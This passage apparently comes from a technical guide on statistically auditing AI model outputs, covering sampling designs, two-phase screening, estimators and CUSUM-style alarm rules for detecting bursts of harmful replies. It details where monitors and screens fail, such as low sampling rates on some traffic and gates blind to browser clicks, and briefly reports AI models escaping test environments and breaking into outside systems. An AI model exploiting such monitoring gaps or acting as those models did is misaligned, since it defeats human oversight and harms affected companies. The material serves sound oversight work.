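A reviewer who reads outputs without context will fail to recognise some of the harmful ones. If the reviewer recognises a share s of them, and the misses are independent, fs replaces f in the formula. With 300 harmful outputs in six conversations, sampling single outputs is still the better choice unless s is below about 6/300, or 2%. The reviewer can raise s with little extra reading by opening the rest of a conversation only when the sampled output looks doubtful. Opening it every time would use up the reading budget and remove the advantage of sampling single outputs.

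The way a computer makes the draw can also create clusters by accident. A common method is to put identifying data about each output through a hash function, which always turns the same data into the same random-looking number, and to select the output if that number falls in a certain range. Zseby recommends this method for selecting the same packets at several points in a network, and notes that the selection will look random within each connection only if the data includes more than the connection's label. An auditor who hashes only account names will read the same 1% of accounts every day and never see the rest. Hashing only the text of the reply is also risky, because if a faulty system sends the same harmful sentence 300 times, the computer selects either all 300 copies or none, and the chance of detection is 1%. Including a unique number for each output in the hashed data solves both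 problems.

### Quotas and fractions when traffic surges

The auditor must also decide whether the sample should grow with traffic. With a fixed fraction, the reviewer reads the same share of outputs every hour, say 1%. With a fixed quota, the reviewer reads the same number every hour, so the inclusion probability is the quota divided by that hour's volume. The text service produces 41,667 outputs in an average hour, so a quota of 417 is about 1%. The table compares the two methods when volume rises fourteenfold, as Grok's image output did around New Year 2026, and when it falls to a tenth.

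| One hour of the text service | Outputs | Harmful outputs | Detection with a quota of 417 | Detection with a fraction of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume | 41,667 | 300 | 95% | 95% |
| Surge of harmless traffic during the burst | 583,333 | 300 | 19% | 95% |
| Quiet hour | 4,167 | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| Average volume, 0.1% harmful | 41,667 | 42 | 34% | 34% |
| Surge, still 0.1% harmful | 583,333 | 583 | 34% | 99.7% |

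The chance of detection depends on the share of outputs that are harmful when a quota is sampled, and on the number of harmful outputs when a fraction is sampled. A quota therefore works better than a fraction in quiet hours, when a few harmful outputs make up a large share, but much worse in a surge. In the last row of the table, users receive 14 times as many harmful outputs as in the row above, but the quota is no more likely to catch one.

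The drawback of sampling a fixed fraction of outputs is that the workload grows with the number of outputs. During Grok's surge, its output rose from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000. A team that could examine 350 images a day would have kept up with a 1% sample before the surge. Nine days into the surge, it would have had a backlog of about 41,000 images, almost four months' work. The sample would have contained plenty of evidence, but much of it would still have been unexamined.

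Google faced this choice with Dapper, a tool that records how requests pass through its data centres. According to High Scalability's *Paper*, a summary of the design, Google first sampled at a uniform rate, then began moving to a target number of records per unit of time, which gives busy workloads a lower sampling rate. The summary also says Google was not worried about missing problems, because meaningful patterns recur and sampling eventually finds them. That is reasonable for slow software that delays thousands of requests every day, but a burst of 30 harmful outputs may never recur.

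An auditor can combine the two rules and read 417 outputs an hour or 1% of the traffic, whichever is more. This gives the higher of the two detection probabilities in every row of the table, but reviewers must still read more outputs when traffic surges. If they cannot keep up, it is better to draw the full 1%, have them read a random part of it immediately, and store the rest. The part they read immediately works like a quota, and they can read the stored outputs later if something in it looks wrong. The auditor should also record each output's inclusion probability, because a sample with an hourly minimum over-represents quiet hours, and any estimate of the average rate must correct for that.

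## Reviewing riskier outputs more often

An auditor who samples every output at the same rate must review 45% of the stream for a 95% chance of catching a burst of five harmful outputs. No team of reviewers can read that many outputs from a busy service. But a computer can quickly screen every output, and reviewers can then concentrate on the ones that look suspicious. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling.

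In the first phase, a screen scores every output for how likely it is to be harmful. The screen is an automatic check that takes little compute, such as a small classifier or a list of telltale phrases. In the second phase, a computer draws outputs for the reviewer, giving high-scoring outputs a high inclusion probability and the rest a small but nonzero one. Many false positives from the screen are acceptable, because it only affects which outputs the reviewer is likely to read, and the reviewer decides which are harmful. The figures below assume, as before, that the reviewer recognises every harmful output.

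### What the screen adds, and when it fails

Suppose the auditor of the invented text service can review 5,000 of its million daily outputs. Each day, the screen flags the 5,000 outputs with the highest scores, which on average include 80% of the harmful ones. The auditor reviews 4,000 of the flagged outputs and 1,000 of the other 995,000, choosing at random within each group. A flagged output then has an 80% chance of being reviewed, and an unflagged one has about a 0.1% chance.

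If a burst produces five recipes for a poison, an auditor who draws all 5,000 outputs uniformly has a detection probability of 1 − 0.995^5, or 2.5%. With the screen, each recipe reaches the reviewer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.64. If the screen's misses are independent, so that missing one recipe doesn't change its chance of missing another, the detection probability is 1 − 0.36^5, or 99%.

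Independence is a poor assumption for a burst. The five recipes probably have the same cause and resemble one another, so a screen that misses one is likely to miss the others. At the extreme, the screen recognises either the whole burst or none of it. It still recognises 80% of harmful outputs on average, but the detection probability is now

0.8 × (1 − 0.2^5) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.999^5),

which is about 80%. Partial correlation does less damage. If the screen recognises every output in half of all bursts and 60% of the outputs in the other half, the average is again 80%, and the design catches 98% of bursts of five.

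The worst case is a kind of harm that the screen never detects, perhaps because its builders didn't think of it. Only the 1,000 random reviews can then find the burst, and they have a 0.5% chance of doing so, compared with 2.5% for uniform sampling.

### Estimating the total from an unequal sample

The auditor also wants to know how much harm there was altogether. A plain count of finds would mislead, because the reviewer reads most of the flagged outputs and hardly any of the others. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. It weights each find by 1 divided by its inclusion probability π:

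estimated total = sum of y/π over all the outputs that the reviewer reads,

where y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Any given output enters the sum with probability π and then adds y/π, so on average it adds exactly y, and the estimate is right on average. This works only if π is above zero for every output. If the auditor never reviews some group of outputs, the harm in that group is missing from the estimate, however large it is.

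On an ordinary day the text service produces 100 harmful outputs, of which the screen flags 80. The reviewer finds about 64 of these, and each counts as 1.25, which makes 80. The reviewer finds one of the 20 unflagged harmful outputs only about one day in 50, but each one found counts as 995. So the estimate is near 80 on most days and jumps above 1,000 when the reviewer finds an unflagged one. It averages 100 in the long run but is almost never close to 100 on any one day, and an auditor who sees it jump should not conclude that a thousand people were harmed. Over a year, the reviewer can expect to find about seven unflagged harmful outputs, which gives an estimate of roughly 7,300 that the screen missed, give or take 2,700.

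For estimation, the auditor can divide the 5,000 reviews better by using a rule that Jerzy Neyman set out in 1934. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to N × S, where N is the size of the group and S is the standard deviation of y within it. When a small share p of a group is harmful, S is close to the square root of p. Flagged outputs in the example are about 800 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, so the auditor should sample them at about 28 times the rate (√800 ≈ 28). Flagged outputs then get only 617 reviews, and unflagged ones get 4,383.

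| Reviews of flagged outputs + reviews of others | K = 5, independent misses | K = 5, screen sees all or none | K = 5, screen never recognises it | K = 1,000, screen never recognises it | Standard error of one day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no screen) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 99% | 141 |
| 4,000 + 1,000 | 99% | 80% | 0.5% | 63% | 141 |
| 5,000 + 0 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0, but about 20 too low |
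| 617 + 4,383 (Neyman) | 41% | 39% | 2.2% | 99% | 71 |

Neyman's division halves the standard error but catches small bursts less than half as often as the 4,000 + 1,000 design. An auditor who mainly wants to catch small, severe bursts should therefore review far more flagged outputs than a textbook on estimation would recommend.

### Weighting by severity

Both formulas can account for severity if y measures the damage an output does, not just whether it is harmful. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 flagged outputs concern poisons or weapons, and on average one of those 500 is harmful but does 100 times as much damage as any other harmful output. Neyman's rule would assign this group 1,533 reviews, about three times its number of outputs. The auditor therefore reads all 500 and uses the same rule to divide the remaining 4,500 reviews, assigning 526 to the other flagged outputs and 3,974 to the unflagged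 ones.

The result is very sensitive to guesses about what the screen misses. If just one of the 20 unflagged harmful outputs were equally severe, the rule would assign 97% of all reviews to the unflagged group. The auditor knows least about that group, so it is unwise to trust the rule's exact figures for it.

To catch harm, an auditor can use a simpler ranking and review the outputs where the chance of harm multiplied by its severity is highest. A poison question with a 1 in 500 chance of a harmful answer at severity 100 scores 0.2, while an ordinary flagged output with a 1 in 57 chance of harm at severity 1 scores less than 0.02. But an auditor who followed this ranking strictly would never review low-scoring outputs, and so would never find out that a low score was wrong.

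### Why some reviews must stay random

The 1,000 random reviews in the example add almost nothing to the chance of catching five recipes. An auditor who moved those reviews to the flagged outputs could read every flagged output.

However, moving them would gain little. If the screen misses each recipe independently, the chance of detecting the five-recipe burst would rise from 99.4% to 99.97%. If the screen recognises either all five recipes or none, the chance would stay at 80%. But the auditor would lose any chance of catching a large burst that the screen cannot recognise. The random reviews have a 63% chance of catching such a burst if it contains 1,000 harmful outputs, and a 95% chance if it contains about 3,000. If the fault persists or returns, they have another chance of catching it each day.

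The random reviews are also the only evidence that the screen recognises 80% of harmful outputs. An auditor who reads only flagged outputs can measure how many flags are correct, but not how much harm went unflagged. In the table, the 5,000 + 0 design underestimates the ordinary day's total by only 20, which is less than the standard error of any other design, but an auditor using it could not tell whether the shortfall was 20 or 20,000.

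Even with random reviews, the screen's miss rate takes a long time to measure. In a month the auditor would expect to find 0.6 unflagged harmful outputs, and in more than half of months would find none. The measured rate also applies only to the mixture of harm that occurred during the measurement, so a screen that flags 80% of the insults, threats and recipes in an ordinary year may flag none of the harmful outputs from a faulty update the next month.

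### Gates, rankings and unusual traces

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a screen on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using a browser. The screen, which they call a gate, is a set of rules. Some rules select single risky actions, and others select sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model then audits each selected action, taking into account what the agent did before it. The same language model had earlier improved the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using separate practice runs.

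The test replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. When the auditor examined every action, it made 8.15 audits per run, caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. With the gate, it made 2.33 audits per run, caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs, and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. The gate therefore cut audits by 71% and lowered detection by about nine percentage points. However, 14 of the 59 detections with the gate occurred only because the auditing model's provider refused to process the request, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a flag. If refusals didn't count as flags, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% with the gate and 64.2% without it.

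The gate's misses show how correlated errors arise. Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that mattered: a software upgrade, a call to a programming interface outside its keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two clicks in a browser. The log recorded each click by the number of the page element, without the text on the button, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked. If a fault made many agents do harm by clicking, this gate could miss every case. Auditing a random one in 20 of the skipped actions would add roughly 0.3 audits per run. If each run contained one harmful click, these checks would have a 95% chance of covering at least one such click within 59 runs, although the auditor would still have to work out what the click did.

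A good screen also needs tuning. Before tuning, the gated system made 6.64 audits per run, nearly three times as many as afterwards, and caught only 37% of the unsafe runs. The tuning changed both the rules and the auditor's instructions, so part of the later gain must come from the better instructions.

A screen can also be trained on past failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) looks for prompts that occasionally make a model give an unsafe answer. The researchers gave 5,694 prompts to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five answers to each. They trained a classifier on the results and used it to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer. Then they collected 150 new answers to every prompt to see which of these apparently safe prompts would produce an unsafe answer.

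For Qwen, 790 of 4,923 prompts had hidden failures. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of them, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Gemma, it contained 18.7%. The ranking helps, but about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Collecting 150 answers per prompt instead of five doubled the number of Qwen prompts known to fail, from 771 to 1,554, while the overall share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall share, but far too few to find the dangerous prompts.

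Some simpler rankings also worked for both models. Picking the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed worked 2.40 times as well as random choice for Qwen and 1.68 times as well for Gemma. But picking the longest prompts first worked 1.64 times as well as random choice for Gemma and only 0.82 times as well for Qwen. An auditor should therefore retest a screen whenever the developer changes the model.

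Both of these screens look for known kinds of harm. Engineers who monitor software had already tried looking for anything unusual. *Sifter* (Las-Casas, Papakerashvili and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to sample traces, the records of how a request passes through a large computer system. Many companies kept a uniform random sample of traces, sometimes only 0.1%, and most of that sample showed the same routine operations. Google's Dapper, for example, decided whether to record a request when it arrived, before anything unusual could have happened. Sifter waits until the trace is complete. It maintains a statistical model of typical behaviour, uses it to predict each new trace, and is more likely to keep the traces it predicts badly.

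Such a screen needs no list of known harms, so it has some chance of flagging a new kind. Las-Casas and colleagues criticise hand-made lists because engineers usually add an item only after the problem has occurred. They update Sifter's model with every trace, including those Sifter discards, because training only on the unusual traces it keeps would distort the model's estimate of what is usual.

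The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI outputs. First, it can miss harmful outputs that look routine, such as a polite, fluent reply containing a dangerous error. Second, the model adapts to changes in the system, so the outputs of a long enough burst will become typical and lose their high scores. An auditor could slow this down by also comparing outputs with a fixed model of an earlier, well-examined week.

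### Estimating rare outputs by running the model again

Researchers have developed another way to study rare harmful outputs, which is to alter the model so that they become common. The method is importance sampling, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model produces the output x, and q(x) the probability that an altered model does. The researcher samples from the altered model and gives each harmful output the weight

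w = p(x)/q(x).

The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples estimates the real model's harm rate. Like Horvitz and Thompson's method, this approach oversamples the interesting cases and then corrects exactly for the oversampling.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply with probability one in 10,000, and the altered model does so with probability one in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the real model would probably contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 50, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, which is the real model's correct rate.

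Dorman and colleagues tried the approach on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to safety by creating unsafe versions of the models under test. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

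Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create the altered model by reversing the changes that safety training made to a model's word probabilities. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. Like a screen, the altered model can miss some forms of failure. When it did, simple reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off, and they had to extrapolate from the altered model's failure rate instead.

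These methods can help before an update goes live, when the developer can test the new version on likely prompts. They are much less useful for finding a burst that has already happened, because they require running the model again. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires two versions of the model and the full word probabilities from both. A burst may come from a configuration that no longer exists. In July 2025, for example, discarded instructions were back in Grok's code for 16 hours, and running today's Grok, however many times, would not show how it behaved then. If the developer has archived the exact model, instructions and requests, an auditor can recreate the burst and estimate how likely each harmful reply was, but the auditor first has to know which hours to recreate.

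Forecasting has a similar limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict the worst behaviour among a very large number of requests from a small test. The method estimates how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour and extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. With 900 test requests, 86% of the forecasts of misuse for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. According to a footnote, data from a trial release can partly make up for a difference between them, but not for changes over time, which include bursts.

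### If monitors can read everything

AI systems can now monitor other AI systems, which may make sampling seem out of date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

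The argument for full coverage is strong where harm is severe and the monitor is good at recognising it. Detection then doesn't depend on K, and a single harmful output can be enough to raise an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is judging its own system with hindsight, after expanding it because of the attack. But a day's warning would have been far more useful than any estimate made afterwards from a sample of the logs.

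Random reviews are still needed when a monitor reads every output, because it can fail to recognise a harmful one. A monitor that reads everything, with people checking all its flags, is the 5,000 + 0 design in the table above. This design catches over 99.9% of five-output bursts if the monitor's misses are independent, 80% if it recognises either all the outputs in a burst or none of them, and 0% if it never recognises that kind of harm. To improve the last two figures, the developer needs a better monitor or a different one alongside it, and random reviews to show where the present one fails.

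Developers' monitoring also did not cover everything in 2026. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring did not extend to all training and other runs with tools, and its technical report describes covering all such work as a goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was published at the end of August, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. It says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of its staff's use of AI agents.

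ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a longer Anthropic document, lists the share of each type of traffic that the company's monitors read. These are unequal inclusion probabilities in practice, and the last column works out what they imply if the monitor draws each output separately and recognises all harm.

| Type of traffic | Share that the monitor reads | Harmful outputs needed for a 95% chance that it reads at least one |
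|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

These rates focus most of the effort on agents that can act, with a small random sample of the rest. At the rate in the bottom row, there is only a 2% chance that any output from a burst of 100 harmful ones reaches the monitor. A second automatic stage removes false positives, and researchers then manually review about 50 cases a week.

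A screen can also be missing from an entire channel. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

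A tiny random sample would reveal a gap like this quickly, even if none of the sampled outputs were harmful. Those exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day, so drawing one in 100,000 would yield about four a day, and a reviewer would see that they had no classifier score. This works only if the auditor samples from the servers' own record of everything they produced, because the screen's log contains only outputs that the screen processed.

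## Raising an alarm from the sampled results

The auditor needs a rule for deciding when the reviewers' results justify an alarm. A find, meaning a reviewed output that the reviewer judges harmful, may be the first sign of a burst or one of the harmful outputs that occur in ordinary times. Raising an alarm at every find can produce many false alarms, but waiting for more finds may delay the alarm until after a short burst has ended. The figures below assume that reviewers make no mistakes, except where the text gives an error rate.

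### Alarms on a single find

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a sampled output exceeds a set severity. This suits harms that normally almost never occur. Suppose the invented text service gives out a working poison recipe once in ten million outputs in ordinary times. An auditor who reads 5,000 random outputs a day reads about 1.8 million a year, so the rule would raise a false alarm about once every five and a half years. Even then, the auditor would have found a real recipe, which somebody should investigate anyway.

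A rule that considers only the latest result is called a Shewhart test. Heydari and Tajer (2018), in *Quickest Search for a Change Point*, proved that no other rule does better when the alarm must come on the first result after a change begins. All earlier results then date from before the change, so remembering them doesn't help. They compared rules with the same minimum average time between false alarms, and assumed that the auditor knows how results are distributed before and during the change.

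The single-find rule works badly for more common kinds of harm. One in 10,000 of the text service's ordinary outputs is harmful, so 5,000 random reviews a day yield a find every other day on average, or about 180 false alarms a year. Reviewing mostly flagged outputs makes this worse. The 4,000 + 1,000 design described earlier yields about 64 finds on an ordinary day. Reviewer mistakes also cause false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly takes one harmless output in 10,000 for a poison recipe, the auditor who expected a false alarm every five and a half years will get one about every two days. Having a second person check severe finds before the alarm goes out would prevent most of the false alarms caused by reviewer mistakes.

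According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), repeated false alarms make people trust the monitor less and respond less readily to the next warning, and somebody has to investigate each alarm before dismissing it. So for common kinds of harm, the auditor should raise an alarm only after several finds close together.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard way to combine results is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It is a running score that rises with each harmful output and falls slightly with each harmless one. Hospitals can use it to notice a rise in failed treatments. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which tracks whether each patient had a bad outcome within a set number of days. An auditor can apply the same version to outputs instead of patients.

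The auditor first chooses two rates: the baseline rate p₀ and a burst rate p₁ that would be worth catching. Each result then changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is during a burst than in ordinary times. A find changes it by

ln(p₁/p₀),

and a harmless result by

ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)],

which is slightly negative. If the score would fall below zero, the auditor sets it to zero, so that a long quiet period does not build up a deficit that a burst must first make good. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h.

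With a baseline rate of 0.1%, a burst rate of 5% and a threshold of 5, each find adds ln 50, or 3.91, to the score, and each harmless result subtracts 0.050. The first find lifts the score from 0 to 3.91, which is too low to raise the alarm. A second find after 30 harmless results lifts the score from 2.40 to 6.31 and raises the alarm, but after 60 harmless results it lifts the score only from 0.89 to 4.81. Two finds can raise the alarm only if the second comes within 57 reviewed outputs of the first. After 78 harmless results, the score is back at zero and the first find no longer affects it.

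The same numbers give the false-alarm rate. In ordinary times, a reviewer makes one find per 1,000 reviews, and the chance of another within the next 57 reviews is 1 − 0.999^57, or 5.5%. After the first find, it takes 18 more on average before two are close enough together to raise an alarm, for a total of about 19,000 reviews. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day would have a false alarm about every six months.

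The rule is more likely to catch a burst if the reviewer reads more outputs while the burst lasts. A reviewer who reads 20 finds two or more harmful outputs only 26% of the time. A reviewer who reads 100 finds two or more 96% of the time, and they are close enough together to raise the alarm 95% of the time. The table compares this threshold with two others.

| Rule | Average reviews between false alarms | Alarm if 20 outputs are reviewed in the burst | If 50 | If 100 |
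|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any find (threshold 3) | 1,000 | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| Two finds close together (threshold 5) | 19,000 | 26% | 72% | 95% |
| Three finds close together (threshold 8) | About 350,000 | 8% | 46% | 86% |

Each additional harmful output that reviewers must find before raising an alarm makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. With 100 reviews in the burst, this stricter rule lowers the probability of detection only a little, but with 20, it removes most of it. An auditor who expects short bursts should therefore choose a low threshold and make the first response to an alarm easy to carry out, such as reading more outputs before alerting anyone.

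The rule also detects bursts with harm rates other than 5%, but less reliably when the rate is lower. If only 1% of outputs are harmful during the burst, reviewing 100 outputs raises the alarm about 23% of the time.

An error in the baseline rate produces a larger error in the false alarm rate. Suppose the true baseline is 0.2%, not 0.1%. Finds then occur twice as often, and each is about twice as likely to be followed closely by another, so false alarms come about every 5,000 reviews instead of every 19,000. An auditor could easily make such a mistake, since ten finds in 10,000 past reviews give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the baseline.

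### Bursts that end before the alarm

If the harm rate rises to 5% and stays there, the CUSUM with threshold 5 raises the alarm after about 41 reviews on average. Statisticians usually judge alarm rules by this kind of average delay, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay among all rules with the same average time between false alarms. But his proof applies to changes that last until they are detected. If a burst ends after 20 reviews, the average delay is of little use to the auditor, who needs to know the chance of an alarm before the burst ends, which is only 26%.

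Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, propose a different criterion for changes that end, the probability that the alarm comes within a set time. They accept that average delay can be a reasonable measure for changes like air pollution or water contamination, which are worth detecting even after they end. For an attack that will hit its target within minutes, they count an alarm after the deadline as a miss. Bursts of harmful outputs fall between these cases, because a late alarm is less useful than a prompt one but still worth having.

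They also want a different limit on false alarms. The usual limit is on the average number of results until a false alarm, but a high average still allows a high risk of a false alarm at a particular time. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives an extreme example. A detector makes one random draw when it starts. With probability 99%, it raises an alarm on the first result, regardless of its value. Otherwise, it reviews every output and uses a threshold so high that false alarms are 100 times rarer than required. The overall average meets the requirement, but the detector is useless in 99% of runs.

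Sokolov and his co-authors therefore limit the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m results, given that there has been none before it. For many rules, including CUSUM, the time to a false alarm is roughly memoryless, meaning that the risk in the next stretch hardly depends on how long the monitor has already run. If the average time between false alarms is R results, this probability is then about

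1 − (1 − 1/R)^m.

For the CUSUM with R = 19,000, the chance of a false alarm in the next 1,000 reviews is 5.1%. In the simulations by Sokolov and colleagues, the approximation was within about 12% of the correct value for every rule they tested.

### Forgetting old results

CUSUM can combine evidence from any stretch of the past, however long. If the auditor knows something about how long bursts last, it makes sense to ignore results that are too old to belong to the same burst. There are two common ways to do this.

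The window-limited CUSUM uses only the latest M results. After each new result, the auditor adds up the changes in score for the latest result, the latest two, the latest three and so on up to the latest M, and raises an alarm if any of these sums reaches the threshold. This suits an auditor who knows the longest a burst might last.

The finite moving average always adds up the latest M results, which suits an auditor who knows how long the burst will be. With a single baseline rate and a single burst rate, the sum depends only on how many of the M results are finds, so the rule raises an alarm when the latest M reviews contain c or more finds. The CUSUM in the example is almost the same as this rule with c = 2 and M = 58. It differs only when three or more finds are spread out a little further.

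Sokolov and colleagues compared the rules on random numbers from a normal distribution whose mean briefly rose by one standard deviation. They also tested a modified moving average that can raise an alarm from the start, without waiting for the M results the standard version needs, using thresholds adjusted for the smaller number of results. The table gives the probability of detecting the change before it ended, for the least favourable starting time and averaged over a range of equally likely durations.

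| Rule | Change lasts 5–10 results, false-alarm chance 5% | 5–10 results, 0.1% | 7–15 results, 5% | 7–15 results, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 63.3% | 12.9% | 78.1% | 31.7% |
| Window-limited CUSUM | 63.5% | 17.3% | 78.3% | 32.5% |
| Standard moving average | 62.1% | 15.6% | 76.8% | 28.2% |
| Modified moving average | 66.3% | 16.7% | 79.5% | 29.6% |

(The false-alarm chance is for any 10 results in the shorter case and any 15 in the longer.)

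The modified moving average did best when the researchers allowed more false alarms, and the window-limited CUSUM did best when they allowed very few. But the rules differ by only a few percentage points, while cutting the allowed false-alarm chance from 5% to 0.1% lowers performance by about 50 points. An auditor will usually gain more from reading more outputs during a burst than from using a better rule.

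Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting the window length to the longest plausible burst duration for the window-limited CUSUM and to the shortest for the moving average. A moving average window longer than the burst dilutes it with ordinary results. In their simulations with changes lasting 5 to 10 results, the window-limited CUSUM did better with a window length of M = 10 than with M = 5, while the modified moving average did better with M = 5.

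For very short deadlines, CUSUM can be the wrong choice. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) counted an alarm as a success only if it came within the first two results of a change. In one of their tests, no single result could be more than five times as likely during the change as before it, so a CUSUM score that started at zero could not reach a threshold above 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, in time. With a false alarm about every 100 results, CUSUM succeeded 9.9% of the time for the least favourable starting time they tried, while the Shewhart test, which judges each result on its own, succeeded 17.6% of the time. A new rule that combines evidence only for changes that could have begun within the last two results succeeded 19.2% of the time.

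The same paper offers a rough guide to how many results must be reviewed during a burst to detect it. The number is the logarithm of the average number of results between false alarms, divided by the average rise in the score per result during the burst. In the example, the average rise is 0.05 × 3.91 − 0.95 × 0.050, or 0.148, and ln 19,000 is 9.85, which gives 67 reviews. Tajer and Heydari prove that if the window is longer than this by a fixed proportion, the chance of detection approaches 100% as false alarms become rarer, although it did so slowly in their simulations. In simulations with shorter windows, the chance fell as false alarms became rarer. At a sampling fraction of 1%, 67 reviews correspond to a burst of 6,700 outputs, of which 335 are harmful.

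An auditor may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period, such as a quarter. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that a CUSUM threshold designed for this purpose gives the same guarantee whether the auditor is looking for a temporary or a permanent change, because the scores are the same in both cases until a change occurs.

### Searching the record for clusters

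The rules so far deal with results as they arrive. An auditor may also want to know whether the finds in a record of several months cluster more than chance would explain, and can test this with a scan statistic. The auditor slides a window of fixed length, such as one hour, along the whole record and notes the largest number of finds it ever contains. The auditor then works out how often chance alone would produce a cluster at least that large somewhere in the record.

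With 5,000 random reviews a day, the text service yields 0.5 finds a day, or 45 in 90 days. On average, each find is followed within an hour by 0.5/24, or 0.021, others. Chance alone therefore produces about one pair of finds within an hour every 90 days (45 × 0.021), so a single pair is no evidence of a burst. The expected number of triples within an hour is 45 × 0.021²/2, or 0.01. An auditor who finds a triple has good reason to look into it, because chance alone would produce one in only about 1% of 90-day periods.

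An auditor who calculates the probability only after seeing the cluster can easily exaggerate such evidence. The chance that one particular hour contains three or more finds is about 1.5 in a million, but the auditor would have been just as impressed by a triple in any other hour. Multiplying by the 2,160 clock hours in 90 days gives 0.3%, which is still too low by a factor of three because a sliding window also catches triples that span two clock hours.

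The scan needs a larger burst than the single-find rule does. At 5,000 reviews a day, the sampling fraction is 0.5%. If a one-hour burst contains 300 harmful outputs, the expected number of finds is 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 19%. That chance rises to 58% with 600 harmful outputs and 95% with about 1,260, whereas 600 are enough for a 95% chance of at least one find.

The burst may have lasted longer than an hour, so the auditor can repeat the search with longer windows. A rule of six finds within 24 hours has about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm somewhere in the 90 days, the same as three finds within an hour. Using both rules raises that chance to about 2%. The auditor can also apply them live by keeping a moving count and raising an alarm at three finds in the past hour or six in the past day.

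### Languages, accounts and model versions

A fault may affect only one language, one version of the model or one group of accounts. Small clusters are easier to spot if the auditor searches each group separately, because pooling all the finds mixes those from the affected group with ordinary finds from the others. Suppose the text service has 20 languages with equal traffic. In 90 days, chance produces about one pair of finds within an hour of each other, but there is only about a 5% chance of a pair in the same language. Two finds within an hour would therefore be worth investigating only if they were in the same language.

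Every additional search adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor searches 40 groups and each search has a 1% false-alarm chance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%, if the searches are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the total false-alarm chance the auditor will accept by the number of searches. To keep the total within 1%, each of the 40 searches may have a false-alarm chance of at most 0.025%. The correction works even if the groups overlap, as languages and model versions do, but it requires stronger evidence from each group. For any one language, the chance of a pair of finds within an hour is 0.23%, so a pair is no longer enough to raise an alarm, but three finds would be.

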